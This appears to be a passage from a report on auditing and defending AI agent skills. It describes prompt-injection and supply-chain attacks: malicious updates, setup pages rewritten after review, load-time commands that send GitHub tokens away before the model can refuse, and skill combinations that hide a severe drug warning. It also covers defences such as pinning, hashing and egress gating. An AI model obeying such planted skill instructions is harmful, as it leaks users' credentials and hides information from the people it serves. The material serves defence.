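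Better instructions can also remove many false alarms. Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompt to address the mistakes they had found, then tested it on new skills from *MalSkillBench*. With GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9 among 150 benign skills, and missed attacks fell from 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones. The new false-positive rate of about 6% would still produce thousands of false alarms on a large registry.

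In the configurations that used a language model, the scanner detected the malicious content in between 64% and 90% of the attacks it missed, but rated it too low or dismissed it. A person can catch some of these attacks by reading the individual findings, including those on skills that passed.

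## When the audited package is not what the agent runs

Even a correct verdict covers only the files examined, as they were at the time. The agent may later run something else, because an author can publish an update, an MCP server can send a new tool description, and the owner of a web page that a skill relies on can rewrite it. Unchanged files can also cause harm, since some applications run a skill's commands before the model reads the skill, and skills that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

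### Updates and changed tool descriptions

The Paperclip skills were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh and malicious six days later. A scan on the first day would have correctly passed them, but the result would have been out of date within a week. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls this risk "update drift" in its Agentic Skills Top 10. According to SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), skills often update automatically, and users have no way to control which version they run. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a malicious update can spread silently to every platform that indexes the skill.

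One remedy is to pin the skill, which means installing a particular version and keeping it until someone approves another. A second is to hash the reviewed files and check that the hash still matches before use. It makes sense to do both, because someone who controls the repository may be able to attach the same version number to different files. The hash should cover the whole folder, because malicious text may be outside SKILL.md, as it was in the Paperclip campaign.

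If a request to Anthropic's API doesn't specify a skill's version, the agent gets the latest one, so a new version uploaded by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what the company's live agents run. Anthropic's guide for companies, *Skills for enterprise*, recommends giving every update a full security review and keeping the previous version in case the new one fails.

A full review of every update takes time, and the company goes without any security fixes in the new version until the review is finished. Reviewers can save time by reading only the changed lines, but a harmless-looking change may alter the meaning of text elsewhere. In Sanko and Tian's release-helper example, moving one line from "Never" to "Workflow" would turn a prohibition into an instruction. Pinning also preserves anything harmful that the first review missed.

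Applications can likewise store a hash of each tool definition the user approved, including its parameter notes and default values. If the definition changes, the application can withhold the tool until the user approves the new version. Since people approve almost every prompt they see, the application should ask only when something has changed and should show the old and new text together. For a remote server, this check covers only the text, so the operator can still change the code behind an unchanged description.

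### Instructions on an outside page

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested what happens when a skill's instructions are not in the package. As The Hacker News (2026) reported, AIR published a skill that offered to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill contained no harmful code, and its setup steps were on a website that AIR controlled. After the skill passed review and people installed it, AIR changed the website so that agents would run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

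*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checked the parts of AIR's account that could be traced on GitHub. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from AIR, which was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A popular skill collection accepted the skill | Hoppe examined the submission and its review on GitHub |
| The skill relied on an outside page for setup | Hoppe read the file, which was still available in September |
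| Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe | AIR's report; plausible, because the scanners examine only the submitted package |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR's report only |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's report only |

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), a second press report, is based on the first and does not independently confirm it. The uncertain number of victims does not weaken the main finding, because Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past many of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

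Hoppe points out that the setup instructions would be sensible in an honest skill for new software. They told the agent to consult the current documentation, install anything missing and not trouble the user with technical details. Only the address was wrong, and a reader who didn't know where Google hosts Stitch was unlikely to notice. But the instruction not to trouble the user loosens oversight, so a reviewer looking for such instructions would have had a reason to examine the setup steps more closely.

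Scanners can detect that a skill depends on an outside page. In a May 2026 audit published on skills.sh (2026), Snyk's scanner flagged another skill for relying on a web address that could control the agent. But a scanner can't check what the page will contain next month, and so many useful skills read outside pages that this warning alone is weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

Pinning the skill does not stop the linked page from changing, because the pinned file contains only the page's address. The reviewer can instead copy the necessary documentation into the skill's folder, where the hash will cover it, and remove the link. The copy will become outdated, which matters most for software that changes quickly. If the skill has to read a live page, someone should check who owns the address, and the agent should have no more access than the task requires. Anthropic warns in its skills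 documentation that even a trustworthy skill can be compromised when its outside sources change.

A trial run can catch such an attack, but only after the page has changed. Zenity Labs ran the skills in August and found the Paperclip attacker's servers still collecting credentials and delivering malware. A trial run of AIR's skill during its review would have found genuine documentation.

### What happens before the model reads a skill

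Claude Code lets a skill's author include commands that the application runs while loading the skill. Their output replaces the commands in the text that the model receives. For example, a skill for summarising code changes can insert the latest changes this way, so the model doesn't have to look them up.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows that the model has no chance to refuse commands that run while a skill loads. The researchers took a public skill that sent the user's GitHub access token to an outside website, and changed it to send the token to their own server. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused to run the skill. The researchers then moved the theft into commands that run during loading. The model again said it would not run the skill, but the commands had already run.

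An auditor therefore has to read the original file, because the model's conversation shows only the output of such commands. A trial run would also record the theft if it monitored the whole machine. An auditor who relied on the agent's refusal would wrongly count the attack as blocked.

Administrators can turn off these commands for skills from users, projects, plugins and added folders. The model then has to collect live information itself, which takes longer but lets it evaluate each command before running it. But in Datadog Security Labs' later tests, Opus 4.7 consistently ran the token-stealing skill without identifying the theft.

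The application may also load a different skill from the one the auditor read. When skills share a name, Claude Code chooses a company-wide skill over a personal one, and a personal skill over a project one. It also finds skills in a project's subfolders and in extra folders that the user adds to a session. An auditor who checks only the personal skills folder can miss the skills in all these other places.

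### Harmless skills that combine into a harmful one

Skills in the same session share a context window, so one skill's output can affect what the agent does with the next. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three skills for reviewing a patient's prescriptions. The first plays down drugs the patient recently stopped taking. The second lowers the severity of any interaction with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each rule has a defensible clinical reason, but together they keep a warning about a severe drug interaction from reaching the doctor.

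Zhu and colleagues call this a skill cascading attack and define it by three conditions: each skill passes a scan by itself, the skills cause harm together during a realistic task, and undoing any one of the changes to the skills removes the harm. Their benchmark has 213 cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. Language models created the cases by modifying real ClawHub skills, and three people checked every one.

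Across eight models in three agent applications, the attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. These figures overstate how easily an attacker would succeed, because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked in a sandbox. The user also has to install several skills that the same attacker controls, which could happen when one developer offers a suite of skills and the user approves it in one step.

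Auditors can review the skills that a team uses together, run them as a set on the team's normal tasks, and compare the final result with the original data. In the prescription example, this comparison would reveal the missing warning. Auditors can't test every combination, because Anthropic's API allows up to 20 skills in one request, and 20 skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Anthropic recommends testing each skill alone and alongside those already installed, and giving each role only the skills it needs. This is mainly to keep skills from interfering with each other, but small sets are also easier to audit for attacks that combine several skills. Getting skills from different developers may also help, because such an attack fails if the attacker doesn't control every skill it depends on.

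### Limits that apply whatever the verdict

An organisation can also reduce the harm from a skill that passes review and later turns out to be malicious, but each of the usual measures makes skills somewhat less useful or slower to adopt.

**File types.** A company can accept only plain-text skills and reject those with scripts, compiled programs or images. Anthropic rates bundled scripts as a high concern because they run with full access to their environment. Images can also carry malicious instructions, as in *MMSkillRisk*. But this rule excludes many good skills that need scripts, and a plain-text skill can still tell an agent to write or download a script.

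**Read-only folders.** Red Hat (2026) recommends setting file permissions so that only authorised users can change a skill. It considers the risk fairly low because an attacker would first need access to the file system, but this seems too optimistic because agents often have that access already. A malicious skill can have the agent write new instructions into the skill's own folder, as in the attacks that SkillDetonate looks for. Making the folder read-only for the agent prevents this, although skills that save notes or settings there will then have to save them elsewhere.

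**Curated collections.** Employees can install skills from an internal collection instead of from public registries. Anthropic suggests recording each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest evaluation, and having someone other than the author review it. Employees have to wait for new skills, and the collection's safety depends on its reviews. AIR's skill passed an ordinary review and got into a public collection.

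Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, limits the damage from a malicious skill but doesn't address the skill's intent, as Lukasz Olejnik's blog points out. Skills on Anthropic's API have no network access, so an agent there could not have opened AIR's website, but the harmless weather skill would not work there either. An administrator who controls the network could allow connections only to the weather service, but an allowlist can't stop a skill from sending the wrong data to an allowed address.

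### RuntimeTickets: checking each message against the task

*RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) proposes a check for this last problem. In its example, a skill writes a report and emails it to the person named in the task. A malicious version also sends that person a file of passwords. Both messages go to the same address, so only their content shows which one is harmful.

The system works in four steps:

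1. The host, which runs the agent, specifies who should receive the result, how to recognise a valid result and how much the agent may send. It also has a general list of allowed addresses.
2. A language model reads the task and the numbered lines of SKILL.md. It proposes a "ticket" of obligations that every outgoing message must meet, and cites the lines of the skill that each obligation concerns.
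3. Ordinary code confirms that the ticket only narrows the host's permissions, tests that it allows a correct delivery and blocks incorrect ones, and then freezes it.
4. During the run, a gate that uses no language model checks every outgoing message against the ticket.

For a message e, the three obligations are:

- **Recipient:** r(e) = s, so the message goes to the task's recipient, s.
- **Content:** c(x(e)) is true, so the message's content, x(e), passes the host's test, c.
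- **Amount:** n(ρ) + n(e) ≤ L, so this message and everything already sent stay within the limit, L.

In the example, the password file would fail the content test. If the report had already used up the limit, the file would fail the amount test too. After the run, a program reports whether each obligation was met or broken, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell.

Malicious text in a skill can influence the ticket, but it can't give the agent more access than the host allows, because a ticket can only remove addresses or add conditions. The text also can't change how the gate checks messages, because the gate compares each one with fixed rules.

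The skill's text mattered less in the experiments than you would expect from the method. Every ticket had the same three obligations, whether the skill was malicious or benign. The host's task description had already determined those obligations, and the model only linked them to lines in the skill. The protection therefore came mainly from a precise task description, and the study doesn't show that a model could work out equally good limits from the skill alone.

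Gao and colleagues tested the system on 60 pairs of skills, each with a malicious skill and a benign one for the same task. Of these, 48 came from SKILL-INJECT and 12 from MalSkillBench. In the 30 pairs with contextual injections, the two SKILL.md files typically differed by a single line, so a scanner couldn't separate them by subject or style.

Two scanners judged all 60 pairs. The run-time tests used only pairs in which the harm was an outgoing message that the agent had tried to send in a preliminary run. The main tests used two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, each with two models. The researchers also tested Claude Code, where they could include SkillGuard, a system that checks each tool call. The figures below are shares of skills for the scanners and shares of runs for the other defences.

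| Defence | Where tested | Malicious let through | Benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Before installation | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| SkillSpector | Before installation | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| None | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | 27.5% | 0% |
| List of allowed addresses | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | 0% | 0% |
| None | Claude Code | 33.3% | 0% |
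| List of allowed addresses | Claude Code | 11.1% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | Claude Code | 22.2% | 0% |
| RuntimeTickets | Claude Code | 0% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner passed 11 of the 60 malicious skills and rejected 12 of the benign ones. SkillSpector passed one malicious skill but rejected 32 benign ones. The run-time rates can't be compared directly with these scanner results, because in most runs the agent never tried to send the harmful message. In the OpenClaw and Hermes Agent runs where it did try, the list of allowed addresses let 75% of the attacks through and RuntimeTickets blocked them all.

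RuntimeTickets did not make the agents less useful in this test. The agents delivered the correct result in 68.4% of benign runs with tickets and 66.7% without any defence.

The perfect score depends on favourable conditions. The host had an exact description of a correct delivery, which is rarely available for open-ended work such as research. Legitimate deliveries were unencrypted so that the gate could read them, but most real internet traffic is encrypted, and the gate would have to decrypt it or hold it back. The test was also especially hard on the list of allowed addresses, because the researchers had put the attackers' most common destinations on it. The gate checks only network traffic, so it would not stop a skill from deleting local files.

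The design still suits packages that change after an audit well, because the gate applies the same rules to a message whether the instruction behind it came from the reviewed file, an update, an outside page or a command that ran during loading. Gao and colleagues did not test all these cases, but the protection should hold as long as all the agent's traffic passes through the gate.

### Anthropic's scanning and OWASP's guidance

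Anthropic introduced security scanning of skills and plugins as a beta for its Enterprise plans on August 6, 2026, according to its *Release notes*. A plugin is a package that can contain several skills and other extensions. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that Claude reviews third-party packages when someone uploads or edits them, usually within two minutes. A package that passes the scan installs normally, one with a warning stays usable behind a caution notice, and one that fails is unavailable unless an authorised person allows it. This permission applies to only one version, and Anthropic scans each new version. Scanning is now on by default for Enterprise customers that had not chosen a setting before October 2.

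Rescanning each new version protects against malicious updates, but a change to an outside page doesn't trigger a scan, because the package itself hasn't changed. Scanning also doesn't cover MCP servers, skills shared through them, skills that users create with Claude, skills uploaded through the API, or packages that were in the organisation before scanning began. Some organisations with special data-protection settings can't use scanning. Anthropic says that passing a scan doesn't guarantee safety.

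A newer feature covers part of this gap. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a check, in beta for Enterprise plans, in which Claude sends each prompt and each tool's response to a server the customer runs, and continues only if the server allows it. A customer could use it to block malicious text from a web page before the model reads it. But the check on a tool's response comes after the tool has run, so it can't undo what a malicious script has already done.

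Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for restricting the check to Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 users. Companies on the smaller Team plan can install skills and plugins but have to check them themselves. Microsoft scans every extension in the marketplace for its Visual Studio Code editor for free, and removes malicious ones from users' machines. The criticism is fair, since small companies are the least likely to have someone who can do the thorough audit that Anthropic recommends. They can turn off skills created by users and have one person read each skill before sharing it.

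OWASP's recommendations resemble Anthropic's. For update drift, OWASP recommends pinning versions and checking hashes. It rates update drift as a medium risk, but a malicious update could also fall under malicious skills or supply-chain compromise, both of which it rates as critical. For skills with too much access, OWASP recommends declaring the minimum permissions each skill needs and enforcing them while the skill runs.

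OWASP also recommends keeping an inventory of installed skills and a log of their use. The inventory is a sensible first step for a company that already uses skills. The Hacker News notes that people installed most of these skills without any review, and a company can't pin or recheck a skill it doesn't know it has.
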